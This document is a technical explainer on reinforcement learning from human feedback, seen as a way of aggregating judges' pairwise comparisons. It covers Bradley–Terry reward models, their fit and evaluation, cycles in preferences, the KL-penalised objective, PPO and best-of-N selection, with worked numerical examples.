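# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to aggregate human judgments

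## What the method does and where it came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs and pick the better one, a model learns to predict their picks, and the system then learns to produce outputs that this model scores highly. Developers apply RLHF mostly to language models, the systems behind chatbots. The people comparing outputs often disagree, so RLHF also has to combine many judgments into one standard. Voting rules do this too, and researchers have begun to study RLHF as a voting rule.

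InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank a model's answers to prompts, such as a request for a short story about a bear that befriends a seal. Contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons (judgments that one answer is better than another) and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the roughly 33,000 prompts yielded at least about 200,000 comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a second language model to give any answer a numerical score. It then took another set of about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels. The model being trained answered them, the second model scored each answer, and the training made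 high-scoring answers more likely, without anyone having to read them.

The method has three stages:

1. People compare outputs. A person whose comparisons enter the data is a *judge*; the literature also uses annotator, labeler, voter and juror.
2. Developers fit a *reward model* to the comparisons. This is a learned function that gives each option a number, its score or reward, meant to predict which options judges prefer.
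3. Developers optimise a *policy* against the reward model. The policy is the rule or model that chooses outputs, described by the probability it gives to each possible output. In a chatbot the policy is the language model itself.

Ouyang and colleagues also count three steps, but they start earlier, by training the model on answers that contractors wrote, and they treat collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model as one step. The stages can also be repeated. Judges compare outputs of the improved policy, and a new reward model learns from those comparisons.

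### Why people compare

Human feedback offers an alternative to writing the goal down, which can be difficult. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Writing down its goal would require a formula over sensor readings, and nobody knows the right one. With a rough approximation, the robot often satisfies the formula without doing what its owner wants. Good answers in language are also hard to specify. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that judging them relies on tacit knowledge and subtle trade-offs, and that people recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can define it.

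Judges who can recognize good results could also mark them out of ten, but one judge's seven may be another's five. Comparing two results avoids the need for a common scale. *The Pairwise Paradigm*, an essay by a designer of voting systems for public funding, describes the choice between A and B as the simplest distinction a person can make. This is an advocate's view, and the experimental support is more modest. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people than absolute scores "in some domains", and equally useful for learning what people wanted. In their experiments, contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and typically answered within three to five seconds. They could also mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare, and the researchers dropped the incomparable pairs from the data.

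A bare comparison doesn't record how good either answer is. A judge who prefers the first of two bad answers leaves the same record as a judge who prefers the first of two excellent ones. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings to train their models and a scale from one to seven to evaluate the finished ones.

The reward model saves human time. In principle a person could reward the system directly, but these systems practise for hundreds or thousands of hours, and nobody can watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their system's interactions because the reward model supplied the rest.

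Three similar methods are easy to confuse with RLHF. Imitation trains a system on examples of people doing the task, so it fails when people cannot do the task. Few people could steer a many-jointed robot through a backflip, but anyone can see which of two attempts came closer, and RLHF can learn from those comparisons. Averaging ratings, as a restaurant site does, scores only things that somebody has rated, whereas a reward model can score anything. Voting on each case puts the actual options before the voters every time, so nobody has to guess about unseen options or cases. In RLHF, the judges never see most of what their judgments decide. Halpern and colleagues describe the method as extrapolating from compared answers to uncompared ones, from the chosen prompts to new ones, and from the sampled judges to a wider population.

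In practice, developers usually combine imitation with comparison. OpenAI first trained InstructGPT to imitate answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts, then trained it further using a reward model based on human comparisons.

### Origins

Paired comparison is much older than machine learning, and it grew from two unrelated problems. One was measuring sensation and opinion. In 1927 the American psychometrician L. L. Thurstone studied how people respond to stimuli by having them judge one against another. The other was ranking competitors who have not all played each other. The mathematician Edmund Landau wrote about judging competitions in 1915, and Ernst Zermelo published a method for chess tournaments in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently arrived at Zermelo's model in 1952, and it is now called the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the log-odds of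 one option beating another equal the difference between their scores. Halpern and colleagues trace one of the model's central equations through Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, and at least three later authors, several of whom rediscovered or restated it.

The reward model in RLHF is closely related to the Elo rating system in chess, with a person's choice between two clips taking the place of a match. The gap between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely the stronger one is to win. Christiano and colleagues explain that the gap between two clips' scores likewise gives an estimate of how likely a person is to choose one over the other.

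The other half of the method came from reinforcement learning, in which a system normally receives numerical rewards from its environment for its actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In the early 2010s several groups replaced these rewards with human preferences. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) sorts this work by whether the system used the preferences to learn a policy directly (Wilson and colleagues, 2012), a model of the preferences (Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2012), or a reward function (Akrour and colleagues, 2014).

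RLHF descends from that last approach. According to Christiano and colleagues, Akrour's group worked on tasks with only a few moving parts and hand-coded features, while Wilson's experiments used simulated feedback instead of real people. Christiano and colleagues scaled the basic idea up to deep neural networks and non-expert human judges, and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. They asked judges about short clips instead of the whole runs Akrour's group had used, which gave them about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. Other researchers then applied the method to summarising text and, with InstructGPT, to following general instructions.

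### Measurements or votes

When two of OpenAI's contractors compared the same pair of answers, they agreed 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Much of the theory of RLHF depends on how one interprets the disagreements.

One interpretation treats comparisons as noisy measurements of a shared truth. On this view, one answer really is better, judges perceive this imperfectly, and their errors cancel out as comparisons accumulate. Judges are then interchangeable except in how accurate they are.

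The other interpretation treats comparisons as votes. Judges may understand both answers fully and still disagree about which they prefer. More comparisons then give a more precise measure of the disagreement but don't resolve it, and the outcome depends on whom the developer asked and how the procedure weighs their judgments. Halpern and colleagues argue that fitting a reward model to such data is preference aggregation, whatever its designers intend, and that it belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one collective decision.

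Careless judges and divided judges produce the same agreement rate, so the rate can't be used to distinguish them. Asking each judge the same question twice would help, because a judge who changes answers at random is adding noise, while two judges who consistently give opposite answers really disagree.

Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the fifth group 69.6% of the time. This small drop is indirect evidence that the contractors largely shared one standard. But they had all passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people". The contractors were also not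 the users, so they had to guess what the writer of a prompt wanted, and they could all make the same wrong guess.

Both interpretations can hold within a single dataset. Judges probably disagree about two summaries of a news story mainly through inattention, but that is probably not the main reason they disagree about two answers on abortion. The calculation does not show where one case gradually becomes the other. *The Pairwise Paradigm* calls the Bradley–Terry model "essentially Platonic" because it assumes hidden strengths behind the votes. It contrasts the model with spectral methods, which only summarise the votes, computing weights from the whole network of wins and losses much as Google's PageRank does from links. Yet the essay also credits a 2015 paper with showing that the two approaches are statistically equivalent. The difference between measuring a truth and summarising votes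 therefore lies mostly in what people later claim about the numbers.

### Its place in language-model training in 2026

Human comparisons supplied the reward at the time of InstructGPT, but in 2026 they are one of several sources. *RubricHub* (2026), a paper on automated scoring criteria, says that human preference labels came first, followed by rewards based on automatic checks, and then by written criteria, which extended training to tasks that can't be checked automatically.

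Checkable rewards suit mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare a solution with a known answer or run the code against tests, without relying on a judge's preferences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) says that reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but need human labels and can be opaque, while checkable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can verify. Checkable rewards still require some judgment. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a correctness check does not by itself determine how much to reward correctness, or whether to reward style and brevity too.

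For open-ended tasks, many developers now write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model applies one by one and combines into a score. Among developers that have published their methods, the Chinese company DeepSeek has taken this approach furthest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its models, describes rule-based checks for easily verified tasks. For other tasks, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model trained on extensive human labels. Instead, the model being trained grades outputs against rubrics, and it learns to grade and to answer together, with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Human judgment then has only a small calibrating role, and the method's weak point becomes how well the model applies the rubrics.

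Anthropic took an early step in the same direction with Constitutional AI, which it has used for its Claude models since 2023. Anthropic described two phases. The model first criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and then goes through reinforcement learning in which AI feedback based on the same principles replaces human comparisons. When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. This still follows the RLHF pattern of ranking answers and training on the result, but an AI does the judging. People still take part, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September, lists "preference selection" first among the tasks of its crowd workers, ahead of safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

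OpenAI's documents describe a similar mixture in less detail. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains a model on ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, and then applies reinforcement learning with many reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written specification of model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the final model, but the post does not disclose them. OpenAI listed material from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data for GPT-5.6. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers reinforcement learning for reasoning and does not mention human comparisons, but it is too brief for the omission to prove much. Outsiders cannot work out from these publications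 how much of a leading model's behaviour still comes from human comparisons.

Contested questions still require human judgment as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) grants that in mathematics intelligence can often replace detailed rules, but holds that intelligence alone does not settle trade-offs between values. Somebody has to make those choices, and a written specification changes who makes them and when. Anyone at OpenAI may propose changes to the text, dozens of people have contributed passages, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version. The company also considers public feedback. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution of this kind is itself a product of preference aggregation, and that somebody must still use discretion when its principles conflict. Its drafters argue out their disagreements in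 words, whereas a reward model would average over them, and outsiders can read the result and object to it.

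## How comparisons are turned into a score

Developers turn judges' choices into scores by assuming a formula for how likely each choice is, given the scores, and then searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Reward models usually rest on a *random utility model*. It assumes that each option a has a fixed score r(a), that a judge perceives this score with some random error, and that the judge picks whichever option looks better at the time. The chance that a beats b then depends only on the gap between their scores:

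P(a beats b) = F(r(a) − r(b))

F rises from 0 to 1, and its shape depends on how the errors are distributed. Normally distributed errors give Thurstone's model. Errors from a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with one long tail, give the Bradley–Terry model, in which F is the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). In the Bradley–Terry model, two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring option has a 73% chance if the gap is 1, 88% if it is 2, and 95% if it is 3.

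Under this model, the probability of one recorded choice is σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and since −ln σ(t) = ln(1 + e^(−t)), the most likely scores are those that minimise

Loss = Σ ln(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

The scores are fitted by minimizing the logistic loss. A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the winner's score is two points above the loser's, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the winner's is two points below. Pairs scored in the wrong order therefore influence the fit most, while pairs already in the right order by a wide margin have little effect.

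The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Developers fix the level by convention, for instance by making the average zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes a proof that shifting the scores by a different amount for each prompt also leaves every predicted preference unchanged. An answer that scores 5 on a request for a poem is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 3 on a tax question, because no judge compared the two.

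### A worked fit

Suppose response a beats response b in three of four comparisons, and let d be a's score minus b's. The loss is 3 ln(1 + e^(−d)) + ln(1 + e^d). It is smallest where σ(d) = 3/4, which gives e^d = 3 and d = ln 3, or about 1.10. Winning 300 of 400 comparisons would give the same gap with much less uncertainty.

Now add a third option, c. Suppose b beat c in three of four comparisons, and a also beat c in three of four. The first two results imply that a should stand 2.20 above c and beat it nine times in ten, but a won only three in four. No set of scores reproduces all three results, so the fit compromises:

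| Pair | Observed win rate | Gap from this pair alone | Fitted gap | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 75% | 1.10 | 0.76 | 68% |
| b over c | 75% | 1.10 | 0.76 | 68% |
| a over c | 75% | 1.10 | 1.51 | 82% |

Each fitted win rate differs from the observed rate, but together the fitted rates give the correct total number of wins. Option a won six of its eight comparisons, and the fitted rates also predict six wins (4 × 0.68 + 4 × 0.82). The best-fitting scores always match the total wins of every option, a condition that goes back to Zermelo. When judges persistently disagree, matching the totals in this way averages their votes.

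### From a table of scores to a neural network

A table of fitted scores covers only answers that people have compared, so a model has to score new answers from features of their text. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) built a small model of this kind for long answers to questions. They measured nine features, such as completeness, conciseness and grammar, and fitted a logistic regression to the differences in these features between the two answers in each pair. Coherence and completeness predicted people's choices best. The simple model did about as well as leading language models that judged the answers directly.

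A neural reward model learns its own features. Developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a language model that turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model) and a new layer that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If these features were held fixed, fitting the weights would again be logistic regression on feature differences, but in practice training adjusts the whole network. At each step the network scores both answers in each of a batch of pairs, and the training algorithm changes the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss.

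Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asked who the president of South Africa was, and one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change and advised checking a recent source. The judge preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious. This pair alone doesn't show which of those qualities led to the preference, and training on it may raise the score the network gives for all three. Separating their effects requires other pairs, such as ones where the judge preferred a short correct answer to a long wrong one.

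The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on pairs of answers kept out of training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines this as the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing yields 50%. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the two scores, so a model can do well on the test with badly calibrated scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to get the order right, and offers ordinary yes-or-no classifiers as an alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss. Order is enough for choosing the best of several finished answers, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps.

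A high accuracy can mean different things, depending on what was new in the test:

- **New options.** The model scores unfamiliar answers to prompts from its training data. This is the easiest case if the same language model wrote the old and new answers, and it becomes harder as the policy changes and writes differently.
- **New prompts.** The model has to apply what it learned to other questions. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a test mostly from unpublished prompts by real chatbot users. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor, which reused existing prompts. The new test also had harder tasks and four answers to choose from instead of two, so unfamiliar prompts explain only part of the drop.
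- **New judges.** InstructGPT's reward models lost about three points of accuracy on contractors outside the training group. That group was unusually uniform: according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), OpenAI had selected contractors partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Individual tastes are harder to predict. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests this, the best model stayed below 76% in every subject area.

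### Elo and random walks

Unlike a Bradley–Terry fit, the Elo system updates its ratings after each match, changing each player's rating by a constant times the difference between the actual and predicted results. Each update is a small step towards a lower logistic loss. Elo needs no minimum number of matches and suits players whose strength changes. But its ratings depend on the order of the matches, which is a drawback for votes on fixed items, where the order has no meaning.

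*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) compares Bradley–Terry and Elo on data from Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between the answers of two language models. It examines triples of models in which the first won most of its comparisons with the second, and the second won most of its comparisons with the third. Bradley–Terry ranked the three in that order in 77% of cases, and Elo did so in 68%.

*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) presents the best-known spectral method for comparisons. A random walker moves from item to item and is more likely to step to an item that often beat the current one. An item's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. If *a* beat *b* in three of four comparisons, the walker spends three times as long at *a* as at *b*. The logarithm of that ratio, ln 3, equals the gap between *a* and *b* in the Bradley–Terry fit.

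The two approaches are statistically equivalent on data generated by the Bradley–Terry model, but they can differ on other data. In the three-option example above, the walker spends 60%, 26% and 14% of its time at a, b and c. This corresponds to gaps of 0.85 and 0.59, while Bradley–Terry gives 0.76 for both. Bradley–Terry also supports inference along chains (a beats b, b beats c, so a probably beats c) because its gaps add up, although *The Pairwise Paradigm* presents such inference as an advantage of spectral methods.

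The sources disagree about how many comparisons these methods need. *The Pairwise Paradigm* puts the number for both methods on the order of n² for n items, and suggests that 50 items might need 2,000 votes. Negahban and colleagues prove that slightly more than the order of n log n comparisons are enough when pairs are chosen at random. With fewer, some items might have no chain of comparisons linking them to the rest. For 50 items, n log n is about 200, although the theorem doesn't specify what constant to multiply it by. Negahban and colleagues also report later work showing that Bradley–Terry fitting needs nearly as few comparisons. The proof is the better guide if the Bradley–Terry model holds, and extra comparisons help to reveal when it doesn't.

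Neither figure applies directly to language models, where the items are not a fixed list and judges compare only a handful of answers to each prompt. The network's shared features link the prompts, so the amount of data needed depends on how many features the network must learn and how varied the pairs are.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Judges' time is expensive, and some comparisons teach the model very little. If the model already gives option A a 95% chance of beating option B, the judge's answer will probably confirm that prediction. Statisticians measure the value of a comparison by its Fisher information, which for a single feature is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the options on that feature, where p is the predicted chance that the first option wins. A comparison at 95% provides about a fifth as much information as one at 50% with the same difference between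 the options.

Two nearly identical answers produce an even comparison, but they differ so little that the result gives almost no information about any feature. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, therefore look for pairs with moderate score gaps that also cover a wide range of features. They calculate the information only for the last layer of the network, which keeps the method fast. They found that comparing answers to different prompts made labelling more efficient. Such comparisons also provide the link between prompts that ordinary data lack.

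The best way to choose which pairs to compare depends on how many annotations are available. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that a method based on Swiss-style tournaments collected better data when annotations were scarce, while a method based on the Borda and Copeland voting rules gave stronger rankings when they were almost unlimited. For public funding votes, *The Pairwise Paradigm* suggests tracking the uncertainty of each pair and showing voters the most uncertain ones. Its author guesses that this might reduce the number of votes needed to about ten per item, but warns that early voters could then influence which pairs later voters see.

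Developers can also choose which judges to ask. Some of the methods that Liu and colleagues survey give each judge a reliability number that multiplies the score gap, then choose the judge and the pair to compare together. Most of these methods treat a judge as equally reliable on every subject. They also treat a judge who often departs from the shared score as unreliable, although that judge may have different preferences.

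### Agreement between judges and the accuracy of models

OpenAI's contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and later figures are similar. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 people with at least a master's degree compared long AI-written research reports. At least three of them judged each of the 5,651 pairs. Two judges agreed 71.4% of the time, and the judges were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was highest on law and science and lowest on the arts and daily life. The researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question, which made the choices harder. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs.

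The rate at which two judges agree is the lowest possible value for the upper bound on a model's accuracy, and the true bound may be higher. Lv and colleagues treat their agreement rate, 71.4%, as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels, and their best model reached 65.7%. If, on every pair, 83% of judges favoured the same report, two random judges would agree about 71% of the time, because either might hold the minority view. A model that always picked the favoured report would match a single judge 83% of the time and the majority of three judges 92% of the time. If instead all judges agreed on 43% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, two judges would again agree about 71% of the time, but no model could do better than that.

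Three judges per pair can't distinguish these cases, since both produce unanimous results on about 57% of pairs. Telling them apart requires more judges per pair. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many people's ratings of the same answers to open-ended questions, and found that scores from reward models and other language models tracked human ratings less well where people disagreed or the answers were close in quality. In *TaP*, agreement between people and language models reached 90% in the best case, which confirms that a machine can match a person more often than people match one another.

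Benchmarks with a settled right answer avoid this problem. In the main part of RewardBench 2, a model must score the correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing yields 25%. The best model that Malik and colleagues list, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. A year later, *Skill-RM* (2026) reported 85.0% for a general language model that applies a set of evaluation instructions. A larger version of the same system scored 82.9%.

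Predicting what people actually choose remains harder. *DualEval* (2026) includes a test of two reward models on pairs where a person had picked a clear winner, with 120 to 376 pairs per subject. A public model predicted the winner in 57% of coding pairs and 71% of mathematics pairs, while a proprietary model did so in 74% and 88%. Developers may therefore have better reward models in-house than the published ones. A high benchmark score is also not enough to choose a reward model. Malik and colleagues found that training could go much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

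### Choices that no score can fit

Suppose a beats b in three of four comparisons, b beats c in three of four, and c beats a in three of four. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) gives a short proof that Bradley–Terry cannot represent such a cycle. Equal win rates require equal score gaps, and the gaps around a loop must add up to zero, so every gap is zero and every predicted win rate is 50%. The fit is a three-way tie despite the strong preferences in the data. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) measure how much of a set of preferences no scores can capture. Applied to log-odds, their measure is zero if Bradley–Terry holds exactly. For this cycle it is 1.10, the full log-odds of a three-in-four win rate.

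Researchers disagree about how common such patterns are. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites analyses that found relatively few violations of transitivity. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, call violations common and say that researchers rarely check for them. Part of the disagreement comes from how a violation is defined. Singh and Davidov require the gaps to add up, and the worked example above fails that requirement even though it consistently ranks a over b over c. A weaker condition, weak stochastic transitivity, only rules out cycles. It requires that if a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, then a beats c at least half the time.

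Even this weaker condition is difficult to confirm. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that the usual tests assume transitivity unless the data contradict it, so a dataset can pass simply because it is small. Toyoda's test assumes the opposite and requires positive evidence of transitivity. It needs the same number of comparisons for every pair, and the simulations used 100 to 900 per pair. Data for language models are far too sparse for this test, with a few judgments on some pairs and none on most.

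Pooled data can contain a cycle even when every judge is consistent. If one judge ranks the options a, b, c, another b, c, a, and another c, a, b, then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to a single language model, whose apparently incoherent choices may come from several consistent orderings.

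When results are unanimous, no finite gap minimises the loss. If a beat b in all four comparisons, the loss is 4 ln(1 + e^(−d)), which keeps falling as the gap d grows. The same happens whenever one group of options won every comparison against the rest. The standard remedy is regularisation, which penalises large gaps or adds imaginary data. Adding one imaginary win for each side turns four wins out of four into five out of six, and the best gap becomes ln 5, about 1.61. With 40 wins out of 40, it becomes ln 41, about 3.71, so stronger evidence still produces a larger gap.

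In many language-model datasets, judges compare each pair of responses only once, so every result is unanimous. If each response had its own separate score, fitting the scores to such data would keep widening the gap between winner and loser. A neural reward model can avoid this because the pairs share features. For example, if longer answers win some comparisons and lose others, the weight on length cannot grow forever. Developers also commonly stop after one pass through the data, which limits how far the gaps grow, although Malik and colleagues found that further passes sometimes improved the model.

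## How the score steers what the AI produces

Once developers have a reward model, they have to decide how far to push the policy towards answers that score highly.

### The objective

If training maximised the average score and nothing else, the policy would give the highest-scoring answer to each prompt every time. Korbak and Perez (2022) call this "distribution collapse" in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. A tiny majority is enough to cause it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of two answers that split the judges 51 to 49 in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The majority's answer scores slightly higher, so the policy always chooses it.

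Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, typically a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. For each prompt, they look for the policy π that maximises

average score − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from the new policy π, where π₀ is the original policy, and it is zero if nothing has changed. If the original policy chooses two outputs equally often, the divergence is 0.13 when the new policy chooses them 75% and 25% of the time, 0.37 at 90% and 10%, and 0.69 when it always chooses the same one.

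The number β is the tilt strength. A larger β gives the penalty less weight and pushes the policy harder towards high scores. Ouyang and colleagues, like many others, use β for the inverse, which multiplies the penalty, so a large β in their formulas means a weak push. All values of β below are tilt strengths.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty encourages the policy to keep exploring varied answers instead of settling on one, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy.

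### The solution

This problem has an exact solution. Both parts of the objective are averages over the policy's outputs, so they combine into one:

Σ π(y) [r(y) − (1/β) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))] = (1/β) Σ π(y) ln(π₀(y) e^(β r(y)) / π(y))

Now define a new policy by multiplying each output's starting probability by e^(β r(y)) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(β r(y)) / Z

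With this definition, the objective equals (1/β) [ln Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore π*.

Korbak and Perez interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior belief about what to write, the score as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) uses the same interpretation to explain where the penalty comes from.

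Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt multiplies every term and Z by the same factor, so the policy stays the same and the arbitrary level of Bradley–Terry scores does not matter. The spread of the scores does affect the policy, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. An output that the starting policy never produces keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

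### A divided opinion becomes near-uniform behaviour

Suppose the starting policy gives two answers equally often, and three in four judges prefer the first. The Bradley–Terry fit then scores the first answer ln 3 higher than the second. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by 3, so the resulting policy chooses them 75% and 25% of the time, matching the judges' split. At β = 2, it multiplies the odds by 9, and the split becomes 90% to 10%. In general, when the starting policy gives both answers equally often, the resulting policy's odds are the judges' odds raised to the power β.

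At β = 1, the policy behaves like a judge picked at random. When the score steers it more strongly, it chooses the majority's answer more often than the judges do. Developers choose β, often by trying several values. The comparisons don't determine it, and the judges don't vote on it. For one set of experiments, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports strengths from 0.2 to 20. If judges prefer one answer by 3 to 1, the optimal policy at a strength of 10 favours it by 59,049 to 1. Users would almost never see the other answer, even though one judge in four preferred it.

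Whether amplifying the majority is a fault depends on why the judges disagreed. If three in four spotted the correct answer and the rest were careless, a policy that matched their split would be wrong a quarter of the time, so amplifying the majority is an improvement. Rafailov and colleagues make a similar point about models trained on human text, noting that if half of people believe a misconception, nobody wants the model to assert it in half its answers. But if the judges understood both answers and wanted different things, amplifying the majority removes a sizeable minority's preference from the output.

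The match at β = 1 also requires the starting policy to give both answers the same probability. If it gave the judges' favourite only a 20% chance, training would raise the odds of that answer from 1:4 to 3:4, and the trained policy would choose it only 43% of the time. Xiao and colleagues regard this as a bias that the trained model inherits from the starting policy. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, one side's preference almost disappears.

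The formula describes an ideal. A language model can write far too many answers for anyone to compute Z, and nobody can set the probability of each answer separately. Developers use three main methods to approximate or imitate this ideal.

### Policy-gradient training

Rafailov and colleagues explain why the third stage uses reinforcement learning at all. A model writes in discrete words, so developers cannot trace a smooth path from the score back to the model's weights. Policy-gradient methods get round this by trying answers out and making the better ones more likely. The standard one for RLHF has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed for games and simulated robots. For a language model it works as follows:

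1. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
2. The reward model scores the finished answer, and the training program subtracts (1/β) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). Suppose the score is 1.2, β is 2, and the answer is now twice as likely as it was at the start. The penalty is then 0.35 and the net reward 0.85.
3. A further network, the value function, predicts the net reward. If it predicted 0.5, the answer did better than expected by 0.35. This difference is the *advantage*.
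4. The program adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.
5. After several such adjustments on one batch, the policy writes new answers and the cycle starts again.

Reusing a batch for several adjustments saves effort, but it can change the policy so much that the old answers no longer represent it. PPO therefore clips the incentive. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch, and A the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

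min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where clip() holds ρ between the two limits and ε is often 0.2. A token with a positive advantage and a probability of 10% earns nothing further once it passes 12%. One with a negative advantage earns nothing further below 8%. Taking the minimum keeps the full penalty for changes that make matters worse.

Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Training with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and training with the best KL penalty on each update averaged 0.74. Training with neither averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random.

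That penalty differs from the one in the RLHF objective. Clipping, or a penalty on each update, limits how far the policy moves from its previous version, but the policy can still change a lot over thousands of updates. The RLHF penalty applies to the policy's total distance from its starting point throughout training.

PPO takes a lot of compute because it uses four networks (the policy, a frozen copy of the starting policy, the reward model and the value function) and the policy has to keep generating new answers. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train a model with 6.7 billion parameters, which is small by later standards.

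### Best-of-N selection

Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and filter its answers. In best-of-N selection, the starting policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) considers the case of two equally likely outputs. The user gets the lower-scoring output only if all N draws produce it, so the probability of getting the higher-scoring one is 1 − 1/2^N, which is 75% for two draws, 94% for four, and 99.9% for ten.

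This formula uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gap between them, so best-of-N treats a narrow majority of judges the same as a large one. The table shows how often each method would choose the majority's answer if the AI were equally likely to give each answer at the start.

| Judges' split | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 10 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 94% |
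| 75–25 | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 90–10 | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | 94% |

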